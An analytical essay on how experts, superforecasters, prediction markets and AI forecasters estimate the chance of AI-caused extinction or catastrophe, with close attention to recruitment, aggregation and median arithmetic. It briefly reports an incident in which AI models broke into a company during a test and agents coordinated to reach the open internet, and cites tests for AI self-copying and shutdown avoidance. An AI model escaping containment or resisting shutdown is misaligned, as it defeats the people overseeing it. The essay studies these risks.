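The two groups differed much more on how AI would affect the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. The experts' estimate was about ten times higher, close to the ratio for extinction. Both groups expected AI to become very capable, but only the experts thought it fairly likely that this would quickly transform everything else.

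In their written explanations, the more worried participants expected fast progress, doubted that developers would manage to give AI systems goals compatible with human values, and thought people would keep deploying powerful systems anyway. The less worried expected technical or regulatory limits to slow progress, had more faith in developers, and thought people would refuse to use systems that looked dangerous. Karger warns that this is the organisers' summary of a vast amount of text, selected by research assistants.

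McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement was over how powerful AI would become this century. The groups could disagree about this and still make similar forecasts on benchmarks if, as he suspects, people interpret the benchmarks differently. For example, a sceptic and a worried expert might both expect an AI system to ace a mathematics test, but the sceptic would consider this a narrow skill and the expert would see it as a sign of general intelligence.

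### Why the two camps stayed apart

The gap between experts and superforecasters on AI extinction by 2100 shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio between their forecasts only fell from 12 to about 8. The superforecasters' median also fell, so the gap narrowed only because the experts' forecasts fell further. The change is statistically significant at the 5% level if each forecast counts as independent, but people who had spent months arguing in teams were not independent, and Karger puts little weight on the result. He also thinks news during those months may have reassured the experts.

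In their journal article, Karger and colleagues compare two accounts of how the participants reasoned. It would be odd for each side to learn so little from the other in four months if they were ideal reasoners who collected weak clues about the distant future and updated on them. It would be less odd if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody will ever prove them wrong. As evidence for the second account, Karger and colleagues cite the fact that strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, where a wrong forecast could embarrass them.

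That pattern could also appear without bias. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous around 2045 should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The worried participants' mistakes about other people's opinions are better evidence of bias, but they do not explain why superforecasters, who had been rewarded for changing their minds in earlier contests, didn't do so in this one.

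Some of the exchanges were poor. Karger, who read them as they happened, described a typical one to Rodriguez and Harris, in which an expert based a forecast on *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and they got no further. Other discussions went better, usually when someone pointed out a specific fact the other person had overlooked. An expert who commented on McCluskey's account believed he had persuaded quite a few people to raise their estimates this way, partly by correcting misreadings of the questions.

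McCluskey met many superforecasters who suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He found this understandable, since anyone who followed AI through the news would have seen 75 years of exaggerated promises, with human-level AI always about 30 years away. But he had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he was unprepared to argue the point. His main success was with a man who was mystified by how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey directed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, and this made the problem look solvable. McCluskey thought the man probably had other, similar doubts that they never discussed.

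The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to drop most of the questions and debate the main sources of disagreement, such as when AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but he thought discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. Near the end, teams spent a good deal of time writing summaries for one another, and he learned almost nothing from them.

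Other participants posted similar complaints under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and usually waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Most of their dozen teammates had anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted to set up calls throughout the tournament and could not remember ever changing their mind in a comment thread.

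The groups did converge on one question. Before the persuasion stages, AI experts predicted that the most expensive AI experiment by 2030 would use $10 billion worth of computing. Afterwards they predicted $180 million, close to the $100 million that the most sceptical participants expected. McCluskey, whose own forecast was $12 billion, thought this was important but couldn't tell what it meant. It shows at least that AI experts were willing to lower a forecast by a factor of more than 50 when the subject was concrete enough. They may have been wrong to do so, since convergence can mean that the better-informed side gave way.

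The organisers also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found surprisingly similar forecasts on the short-range questions. If both camps expect roughly the same next few years, events in those years will not show which camp is right, and an argument about 2100 has to rely on general views about technology and society.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may not have been about AI. These people may have seen the world as more fragile in general, or they may have been more willing to write 1% where others would write 0.01%. Arguments about machine learning are unlikely to change either tendency.

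### Who signed up, and who stayed

The organisers looked for people who had studied existential risks "formally or informally", and advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, among other places. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members consider AI one of the world's most serious problems. About 42% of the experts had been to one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Critics can reasonably ask whether differences between the two groups' forecasts reflect ties to effective altruism rather than expertise.

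If the movement's views explained the experts' forecasts, those forecasts should resemble Ord's, which are the best known in the movement. In *The Precipice*, he put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war. Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction, so extinction estimates should be lower than his. The AI experts' 3% is lower, but the nuclear experts' 0.55% for extinction by 2100 is more than five times his figure. It is also 7.4 times the superforecasters' figure, nearly the same ratio as for AI. Only about ten people were nuclear experts, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that specialists worry more about their own subject whether or not the movement shares the worry.

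The AI experts are still open to the same suspicion. If effective altruists made up 42% of them as well, and all of these gave higher estimates than the other experts, the median of the others would lie at the 29th percentile of the whole group, which could be well below 3%. Separate medians for experts with and without ties to the movement would be a better test than any argument from Ord's numbers.

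The organisers acknowledged in their report that the experts who signed up were not representative of their fields. McCluskey, who thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, doubted that the tournament offered enough money or prestige to attract the best experts. He thought those who took part were more competent in their fields than media pundits or politicians, and probably more accurate than random guesses, though perhaps not by much.

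Karger replied to Rodriguez and Harris that selection could have worked in both directions. The most worried experts may have felt they had no time for a 50-hour forecasting exercise because they were busy trying to prevent the disasters. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong and would rather do crossword puzzles. If non-participants on both sides held stronger views than participants, the true gap between superforecasters and experts is wider than the gap the tournament measured. Karger was not very concerned about the expert sample because its estimates resembled those in earlier studies of experts, though those studies may have attracted the same kinds of people.

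Dropout was much higher among experts (51%) than among superforecasters (19%). A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that this was because superforecasters already see themselves as people who spend their evenings on forecasting tournaments, while for an expert doing so is unusual. Experts who agree to take part may therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, the commenter argued, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. To separate the effect of expertise from that of willingness to join, the commenter proposed a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields who would put in the same number of hours.

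If these rates refer to the 169 participants, about 41 experts left early. Since 71 of the 80 experts answered the question about AI extinction at some point, most of those who left must have given a forecast first. This makes the fall in the experts' median from 6% to 3% harder to interpret. If the later median excluded those who had left, and the more worried experts were more likely to leave, it would have fallen even if no one had changed their mind.

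The departures also left the remaining experts outnumbered. Superforecasters usually supplied more than 55% of the answers to a question. An optional question about the amount of computing used in AI experiments had answers from 33 superforecasters, 2 specialists and 5 other experts. McCluskey thought the imbalance created mild peer pressure against the specialists' position, and that superforecasters were probably more persuasive anyway because they had more practice at turning general knowledge into probabilities.

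### Whether more time or later news would have helped

McCluskey's account suggests that many of the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for AI risk, which would give their low figures less weight. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compares them with Samotsvety, a forecasting group outside the tournament with a strong record and higher estimates of the risk, and guesses that its members have spent longer on the subject and know more about the technology. The commenter adds that the two groups answered different questions, so the size of the disagreement is hard to establish.

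Karger replies that more engagement has not produced more agreement. In a follow-up project, sceptics and worried participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk alone, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side changed its views substantially. Karger thought they understood each other's arguments well by the end. This is a good answer to the claim that the 2022 participants merely needed more time, but a weaker one to the claim that they lacked technical knowledge, since people do not acquire that by debating.

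The other common objection is that forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many people who had dismissed AI as hype changed their minds over the following months, and McCluskey wrote in 2023 that he could now point to evidence he had lacked during the tournament. One example was that OpenAI was putting almost as much effort into suppressing some of its models' abilities as into making them powerful.

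The organisers went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most of them stood by their numbers. The sample was small, and forecasters who had defended a position in writing for four months had some reason to stick to it. But the superforecasters' conditional forecast also suggests that the news would not have changed their estimates much. ChatGPT was mainly evidence that advanced AI might arrive sooner than expected, and assuming AGI by 2070 had only raised their median for extinction to 1%. News about AI could have raised it to the experts' 3% only by changing their view of what happens after AGI arrives.

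McCluskey thought the tournament was weaker evidence than the changes of opinion among leading AI researchers since it ended, citing Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI. Both know more about the technology than most of the participants did. However, famous researchers are more likely to make headlines if they become alarmed than if they remain calm, so a list of prominent converts is no substitute for asking a whole group the same question again.

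## Later panels and the effect of who is recruited

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel almost the same question about AI catastrophe. The superforecasters' median for 2100 had barely risen since the tournament, from 2.13% to 2.4%. The experts' median had fallen from 12% to 5%, but nearly all of these experts were new, and the institute had chosen them differently.

### Wave 9 of the expert panel

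The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that the institute launched in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. Participants give forecasts and explain them in writing. LEAP requires much less work than the tournament did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

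Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the event as a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. This is very close to the tournament's definition of an AI catastrophe. The overall medians for 2026 come from Insider.gr, a Greek news site that carried Bloomberg's account of the results.

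| AI catastrophe by | Experts, 2022 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 | Ratio, 2022 | Ratio, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 35 | 3 |
| 2050 | 5% | 2% | 0.73% | 0.88% | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| 2100 | 12% | 5% | 2.13% | 2.4% | 5.6 | 2.1 |

The press figures are consistent with the institute's own conditional forecasts. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the experts' medians were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and the medians for the same years were 1%, 5% and 10%. The overall medians lie between the two at every horizon. Insider.gr reports that assuming rapid progress roughly doubled the odds, while the institute reports a fivefold increase because it compared the rapid scenario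 with the slow one.

Concern rose more than the forecasts for 2030 suggest, because the period they cover became shorter. About eight years remained in 2022, and four and a half remained by Wave 9. The experts' figure barely fell, so their implied risk per year went up. The superforecasters' figure rose tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, though this may partly reflect how people handle very small numbers.

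Superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about serious harm from AI, but less than half as worried about harm on the scale of a tenth of humanity. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The superforecasters gave this 70%, the experts 62% and the public 35%. The institute's written summary includes the public's forecast for this event but not for the catastrophe. The superforecasters' catastrophe forecast for 2050 was about 1.3% of their forecast for the smaller event, and the experts' was about 3.2%.

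Insider.gr reports that participants mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, AI-driven escalation of a nuclear conflict, and an uncontrolled AI turning against humanity. Some of the less worried participants expected warning events to prompt protective rules before any disaster grew that large. One wrote that human decisions would probably be involved even if AI played a supporting role. It is hard to tell whether such a disaster is "directly caused by AI", and some participants argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every other danger that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's total catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

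### Why the experts' median fell

Superforecasters in 2026 are much the same sort of people as in 2022, but who counts as an "expert" varies between panels. Most superforecasters earned the title in the original geopolitical contest, and the rest by forecasting accurately on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The tournament's AI experts were about 30 people who had responded to a call for participants with an interest in existential risk. For LEAP, the institute sought highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and influential policy researchers. Of the 277 experts in Wave 2, 97 worked at think tanks, 60 were economists, and only 120 (43%) were computer scientists or worked in industry.

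A change of this kind could produce the whole fall without anybody changing their mind. Suppose a third of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5% or less. If LEAP recruited people with such views at twice the rate of everyone else, they would make up half of its experts, and the median would be about 5%.

Alternatively, AI experts may have become less worried between 2022 and 2026. LEAP's experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at only 10%, even assuming that AI would equal the best humans by 2030. The tournament's AI experts put it at 12% without any such assumption, when their median date for advanced AI was 2046. LEAP's experts therefore seem to regard AI of a given ability as less dangerous than the tournament's experts did, so any decline in worry was not because experts had stopped expecting powerful AI.

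There is also little sign that people in general became less worried. AI Impacts samples researchers in the same way each time, and its median for extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10% between the last two rounds. The superforecasters, who saw the same news, also raised their estimates slightly. I doubt that only the people most worried about AI became less worried over those four years.

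Recruitment is therefore the most likely main cause of the fall, but we cannot isolate its effect from the published figures. The question's wording also changed slightly, four years of news came in between, and the tournament's participants had debated for months. If anything, the debate makes the fall harder to explain, because the AI experts' extinction forecasts dropped during the tournament, so experts who had no such debate should give higher figures. Asking the 2022 AI experts the Wave 9 question would show how much of the fall comes from experts changing their minds.

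A panel's mix of professions may affect its forecasts less than how its members came to join. In LEAP's first three waves, 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Those questions concerned AI progress, though, and people who agree about progress can still disagree about danger. Prior interest in existential risk, which the tournament's recruitment favoured, seems a likelier influence on forecasts than profession. Attendees at the 2026 existential security summit, who all had that interest, gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100.

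Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive do not explain the remaining gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the previous wave, the median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. In 2022, under a different definition, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than AI experts did. Superforecasters no longer expect it later than experts do, but their risk forecast for 2100 has hardly changed.

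A more basic objection applies to every group. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its authors reposted in 2026, argues that no validated method produces these numbers, so they are falsely precise guesses. One of its authors advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable, so the objection is limited to forecasts of existential risk. If the essay is right, the number depends largely on who is asked. The steadiness of the superforecasters' estimates doesn't show that they are reliable, since people can repeat a guess.

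### Twenty-two people chosen for disagreeing

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It chose participants based on their answers, recruiting 11 who were "concerned" and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all domain experts referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

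According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned group's final median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers.

The first median is about 170 times the second, while the tournament's ratio for extinction was about eight. Most of that difference comes from how participants were selected. An expert who gave 1% would not have qualified for the concerned group, so the 20% does not represent the opinion of AI experts. Pooling all 22 forecasts would not help either. With 11 people on each side, the median falls in the gap between the two groups' forecasts, and one more sceptic would have lowered it to the highest forecast among the sceptics.

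News coverage can select people in a similar way. In September 2026 the economics writer Tim Harford described the stir over a post by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. A colleague who put the chance at 0.1% would have had little reason to post, and newspapers would have had even less reason to report it.

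The project gives good evidence of how much argument can change forecasts. Over eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the concerned median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptical median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments heard during the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31, so the low forecasts did not come from a lack of effort.

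The participants also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change their views of the risk by 2100. These answers were usually due by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that answering this question would, on average, narrow the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of forecasters by about 1.2 percentage points.

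The expected effect is small for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster's probability today is the average of what it would be after each possible answer, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is. For example, a concerned forecaster at 20% might go to 25% if the tests found dangerous abilities and 15% if they did not, while a sceptic at 0.12% might go to 0.2% or 0.04%. If both think the two results equally likely, the gap between them will be either 24.8 percentage points or about 15, which averages to the gap they started with. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about what the tests will find, but the tournament had already shown that concerned and sceptical people make similar short-range forecasts.

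An unexpected result could still change people's views substantially. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities or harmful power-seeking would change their minds. Insider.gr describes a similar incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test and hundreds of AI agents coordinated to reach the open internet. Wave 9 closed before OpenAI disclosed this, so the wave's medians do not show how superforecasters reacted.

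The two camps were much closer over longer periods. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, to a group of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, a major fall in population and very low self-reported well-being. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

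One commenter on the institute's post considered it damning that people with good forecasting records had heard the argument at length and stayed near 0.1%. The commenter wrote that long chains of reasoning about the future usually fail, and that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by admitting a mistake, since their work would be among the most important in history if they were right. This is a fair reason to discount the 20% estimate but a weaker reason to accept 0.12%, because the institute had chosen these sceptics for their low estimates.

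Both groups also considered it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. People recruited through the same network may therefore be partly repeating one another's opinions, and 11 of them provide less evidence than 11 people who have never met.

### Skilled forecasters with higher figures

Forecasters with good records do not always give low estimates. In October 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety considered which dangers might kill more than a million people in a single year within the following ten years. The group published estimates of 10% for AI and 22% for a natural pandemic.

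Six of the seven answered the question about AI, with forecasts of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. To combine them, the group converted each probability to odds, took the geometric mean (the sixth root of the six odds multiplied together), and converted the result back to a probability. This gives 9.7%, while an ordinary average would give 17%. With so few people and such a wide range, replacing one or two members could change the result a lot.

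Samotsvety's event is also far less extreme than an AI catastrophe, which would have to kill about 800 times as many people. In their notes, one forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived and a 20% chance if it did not. Together these imply a 40% chance of the event, the highest of the six forecasts. That forecast includes deaths in wars fought with AI. A superforecaster could consistently give Samotsvety's event a 10% chance and an AI catastrophe by 2030 only 0.1% if they thought nearly all such disasters would kill far less than a tenth of humanity. Samotsvety may well be more worried than most superforecasters, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

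The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) mentions nine "expert forecasters" who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. Their question was at least as extreme as the tournament's. The horizon is a century longer than LEAP's, and some people, such as the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, do expect the danger to come late. But 30.5% is compatible with the superforecasters' 2.4% only if almost all of the risk falls after 2100. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, told the newspaper's readers that the superforecasters are probably closer, but she takes the spread of predictions as a sign that nobody knows.

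Specialists in AI risk can also give high probabilities for events much less severe than extinction. *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), a press release about a study from MIT and the University of Queensland, reports that 272 specialists judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results if nobody took further precautions. With cost-effective precautions, only five types remained above 10%. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, so a financial loss of that size would count even if nobody died. The researchers warn against adding the probabilities together because the categories overlap.

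### Forecasts made by AI systems

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a new project involving Philip Tetlock, uses AI systems as forecasters. They estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a thousand lives or a billion pounds to 10% of the world's population. Harford reports that they put the chance of the largest loss at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, nearly as high as the 9% that the tournament's superforecasters gave for the whole period to 2100.

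The AI forecasts are compatible with the views of both human groups in LEAP, since the experts' 0.3% and 2% and the superforecasters' 0.1% and 0.88% are all below Harford's upper limits. The forecasts of smaller losses may be the more useful part of the project, because some of those losses could happen soon enough to test the forecasters.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. AI systems have done worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, and researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute thought that top superforecasters were still ahead on those. Nobody has yet established how far the systems' skill extends to unprecedented events. If they agree with human forecasters, they may only be repeating published estimates, as may the language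 models that Kauk questioned.

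## What Metaculus and Manifold show

Metaculus and Manifold don't recruit forecasters, so their figures come from whoever found a question and chose to answer it. The figures on the two sites differ widely for nearly the same event. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 2% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive before 2100, a threshold that matches the 2022 tournament's definition of extinction. In June 2026, the largest Manifold market on AI wiping out humanity before 2100 stood at 14%. Some of that gap may come from how each platform turns opinions into a single number.

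### How Metaculus combines forecasts

On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus users move a slider to the probability they believe. The community prediction is the median of these forecasts, with recent ones counting for more, according to the Metaculus FAQ. Suppose five people forecast 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, in that order, and their forecasts have made-up weights of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3. The ordinary median is 2%. The weighted median is 5%, because the weights add up to 8 and, counting up from the lowest forecast, their running total passes 4 at the 5% forecast.

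The community prediction on a question that has been open for years therefore reflects the views of fewer people than its forecaster count suggests. It can also move when users withdraw their forecasts, even if nobody changes their mind. In an example from the FAQ, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the prediction drops to 50%.

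Metaculus does not accept forecasts of 0% or 100%. Its baseline score for a yes-or-no question works out as

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and complete certainty in the right answer would score 100. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* lists the best possible score as +99.9 and the worst as −897, which correspond to p = 99.9% and p = 0.1%. The lowest forecast anyone can enter is therefore 0.1%. That would be a serious problem for short horizons: the tournament's superforecasters gave AI extinction by 2030 a median of 0.0001%, a thousand times below the floor. It matters much less for 2100, where the medians are 1% or more. Somebody who believes 0.001% and has to enter 0.1% is still below the median and has the same effect on it.

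Until November 2024 Metaculus also calculated the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good records and then moved the result further from 50%, a step Metaculus calls "extremising". The two methods were almost equally accurate on questions that resolved in 2021, with average squared errors of 0.107 and 0.108, but their estimates of the risk of near-extinction have differed by a factor of three.

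The Metaculus figures in Hadshar's table, 3.99% for AI catastrophe and 1.9% for near-extinction, probably came from averaging forecasts weighted by skill. Those averages were 3.06% and 1.56% in June 2022 and 6.16% and 3.39% in September 2023, and Hadshar's figures lie between the two pairs. The community predictions on the site today are averaged differently, so a difference between them and her figures does not show that forecasters became more or less worried.

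### The questions and their fine print

| Event | Community prediction | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No humans left before 2100, from any cause | 1% | About 1,700 | November 2025 |
| Population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100, from any cause | 35% | 413 | November 2025 |
| If such a catastrophe happens, AI is the cause | 27% | 433 | October 2025 |
| If AI causes a catastrophe, the population falls by at least 95% | 30% | 304 | Late 2025 |
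| If the population falls below 400 million by 2100, extinction follows within 20 years | 22% | 44 | November 2025 |
| AI brings the population below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% | 76 | October 2025 |
| No humans left five years after AGI arrives | 2% | 142 | October 2025 |

The first question, by jzima, resolves to yes only if nobody is left. A Manifold market on extinction before 2030 uses Metaculus's definition of a human, a biological creature who descends from the humans of about the year 2000 through live births or who could have viable offspring with them. One such person anywhere in the observable universe is enough for it to resolve to no. A trader on that market pointed out that humanity would count as extinct if everybody had uploaded their minds to computers, even though some of them might be happy with that outcome.

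The second question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), starts the Ragnarök series, a set of 2018 questions named after the end of the world in Norse mythology. It counts a decrease from any cause over any period of up to five years. The probability rose from 33% in October 2025 to 35% in November. The number of forecasters was 413 both times, so existing users had probably revised their forecasts.

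The third question counts AI as the cause only if the catastrophe results principally from the deployment of AI systems. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) has a looser test, which requires only that the deaths would have been extremely unlikely without substantial involvement of AI in the preceding year. A nuclear war that began because an AI system misread a radar signal might pass lbiii's test and fail the Ragnarök one.

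will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, starts the clock when another Metaculus question about "general AI" resolves. Its figure was 7% around the start of 2025 and 2% in October. One more question asks when the last human will die if an AI catastrophe causes extinction before 2300. In November 2025 its 71 forecasters had a median of July 2046, and the middle half of the distribution ran from July 2033 to 2084. More than three-quarters of the risk up to 2300 therefore falls before 2100 in their view, and moving the horizon two centuries further out should raise an estimate of AI extinction by a third at most.

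### From any catastrophe to near-extinction by AI

None of these questions asks directly for the probability that AI will kill 95% of humanity. It has to come from a chain of three, which makes it an implied probability, one that nobody forecast:

P(near-extinction by AI) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, given a catastrophe) × P(95% fall, given an AI catastrophe)

= 0.35 × 0.27 × 0.30 ≈ 0.028, or 2.8%

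Together, the first two terms give a 9.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The third implies a 70% chance that such a catastrophe would leave more than 5% of the population alive.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports nearly the same number, putting the Metaculus estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The paper takes the estimate from Possible Worlds Tree, a website that displays Metaculus forecasts, and calls it a mean, although Metaculus builds its community predictions from medians. Because both numbers come from Metaculus forecasts, their agreement confirms the arithmetic but is not independent evidence about the risk. The paper also repeats the website's warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, since forecasters won't lose points for them after extinction.

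The chain gave a much higher answer a year earlier.

| Date | Catastrophe | AI's share | AI catastrophe reaches 95% | Implied near-extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 7.5% |
| Late 2025 | 35% | 27% | 30% | 2.8% |

The implied probability of an AI catastrophe barely moved, from 11.1% to 9.5%, so nearly all of the fall came from the last term, which has been unstable. Its median was 68% among 226 forecasters in October 2024 (Tamay, *Ragnarök Question Series*) and 45% among 241 forecasters by December (Metaculus, *Ragnarök Question Series*, 2019). It was down to 22% by August 2025, when Metaculus displayed it beside the question on a 10% fall, and later rose to 30%.

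The median's fall from 68% to 45% in two months more likely reflects how few forecasts were in the middle than anything the crowd learned about AI. In December 2024 the middle half of the forecasts ran from 13% to 86%, so one large camp thought that an AI catastrophe would very probably kill nearly everybody and another thought it very probably would not. When opinion is split like that, the median falls between the camps, where there are few forecasts, and fifteen new forecasters (or a few old ones returning to revise) can move it a long way. Recency weighting makes the shift larger.

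### What goes wrong when medians are multiplied

The chain rule holds exactly for one person with consistent beliefs. It doesn't hold for medians, even when the same people answer every question.

If three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 30% and 50%, and AI's share of it at 30%, 10% and 80% respectively, their own probabilities of an AI catastrophe are 3%, 3% and 40%, with a median of 3%. But the median answer to both questions is 30%, and multiplying the two medians gives 9%, which is three times too high. The error can also go the other way. If the three had said 10%, 20% and 90% for a catastrophe and 90%, 20% and 10% for AI's share, their own probabilities would be 9%, 4% and 9%. The median would then be 9%, but the product of the medians would be only 4%.

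On Metaculus, the three terms also come from different sets of people. The questions have 413, 433 and 304 forecasters, and nobody has to answer all three. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is close to impossible has little reason to forecast how bad one would be, so the last term may come disproportionately from people who take the danger seriously. They may well be right, but the calculation then multiplies their 30% by an estimate of AI's share that includes the views of much more sceptical people.

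Medians on related questions can be inconsistent with each other. Metaculus says in its FAQ that the figures for mutually exclusive outcomes need not sum to 100%. One earlier set of readings for the causes of a catastrophe had AI at 34%, nuclear war at 30%, other risks at 21%, natural pandemics at 11%, climate change at 6% and nanotechnology at 3%. These add up to 105%, even without engineered pathogens. Scaling the causes down to 100% would lower AI's share and any estimate calculated from it.

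The choice of average also matters, but much less than the spread of opinion. When 371 people had forecast AI's share of catastrophes, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) had a median of 35.0% and a mean of 39.9%. For the last term, the median in October 2024 was 68% and the mean was 60%. By contrast, the middle half of the series' forecasts for AI's share ranged from 13% to 54% in 2025. Using the low ends of that range and of the 13%–86% range for the last term, and leaving the first term at 35%, the chain comes to 0.6%. With the high ends, it comes to 16%. The 2.8% figure is therefore very imprecise, although 0.6% and 16% are not quartiles of actual forecasts of near-extinction, which nobody collected.

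Chains are even less reliable when the terms aren't conditional on one another. On the Manifold market about extinction before 2030, a trader called jack multiplied five probabilities from Metaculus: 50% for weakly general AI by the beginning of 2027, 48% for superintelligence within three years of that, 50% for a bad transition, 75% for an AI catastrophe reducing the population by at least 95%, and 40% for extinction after such a fall. The product is 3.6%. He warned that the real figure should be higher because the events are correlated. For example, if general AI arrives early, superintelligence will probably follow quickly. By late 2025, the last two probabilities had fallen to 30% and 22%, which would reduce his product to 0.8%.

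### Whether the questions contradict one another

Michael Dickens normally more or less believes the forecasts he looks up on Metaculus or Manifold, but he could not do so for existential risk because the forecasts seemed to disagree. His *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* reports a 0.3% chance of human extinction before 2100 from the most active Metaculus question. The Ragnarök series implied a 12.16% chance of a population fall of more than 95% according to the community prediction, or 3.66% according to the Metaculus Prediction. A third question, on how dangerous AGI would be depending on when it arrived, had answers from 9.3% to 50%. Dickens thought these answers might be consistent with the Ragnarök forecasts but could not be consistent with the 0.3% forecast.

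The threefold gap between his two Ragnarök figures can arise without a large disagreement on any single question, because lowering each of three terms by a third cuts their product to about 30% of its original value. Extremising lowers any term that is already below 50%, and weighting users by their track record may have lowered the figure further if the most accurate users were also less worried.

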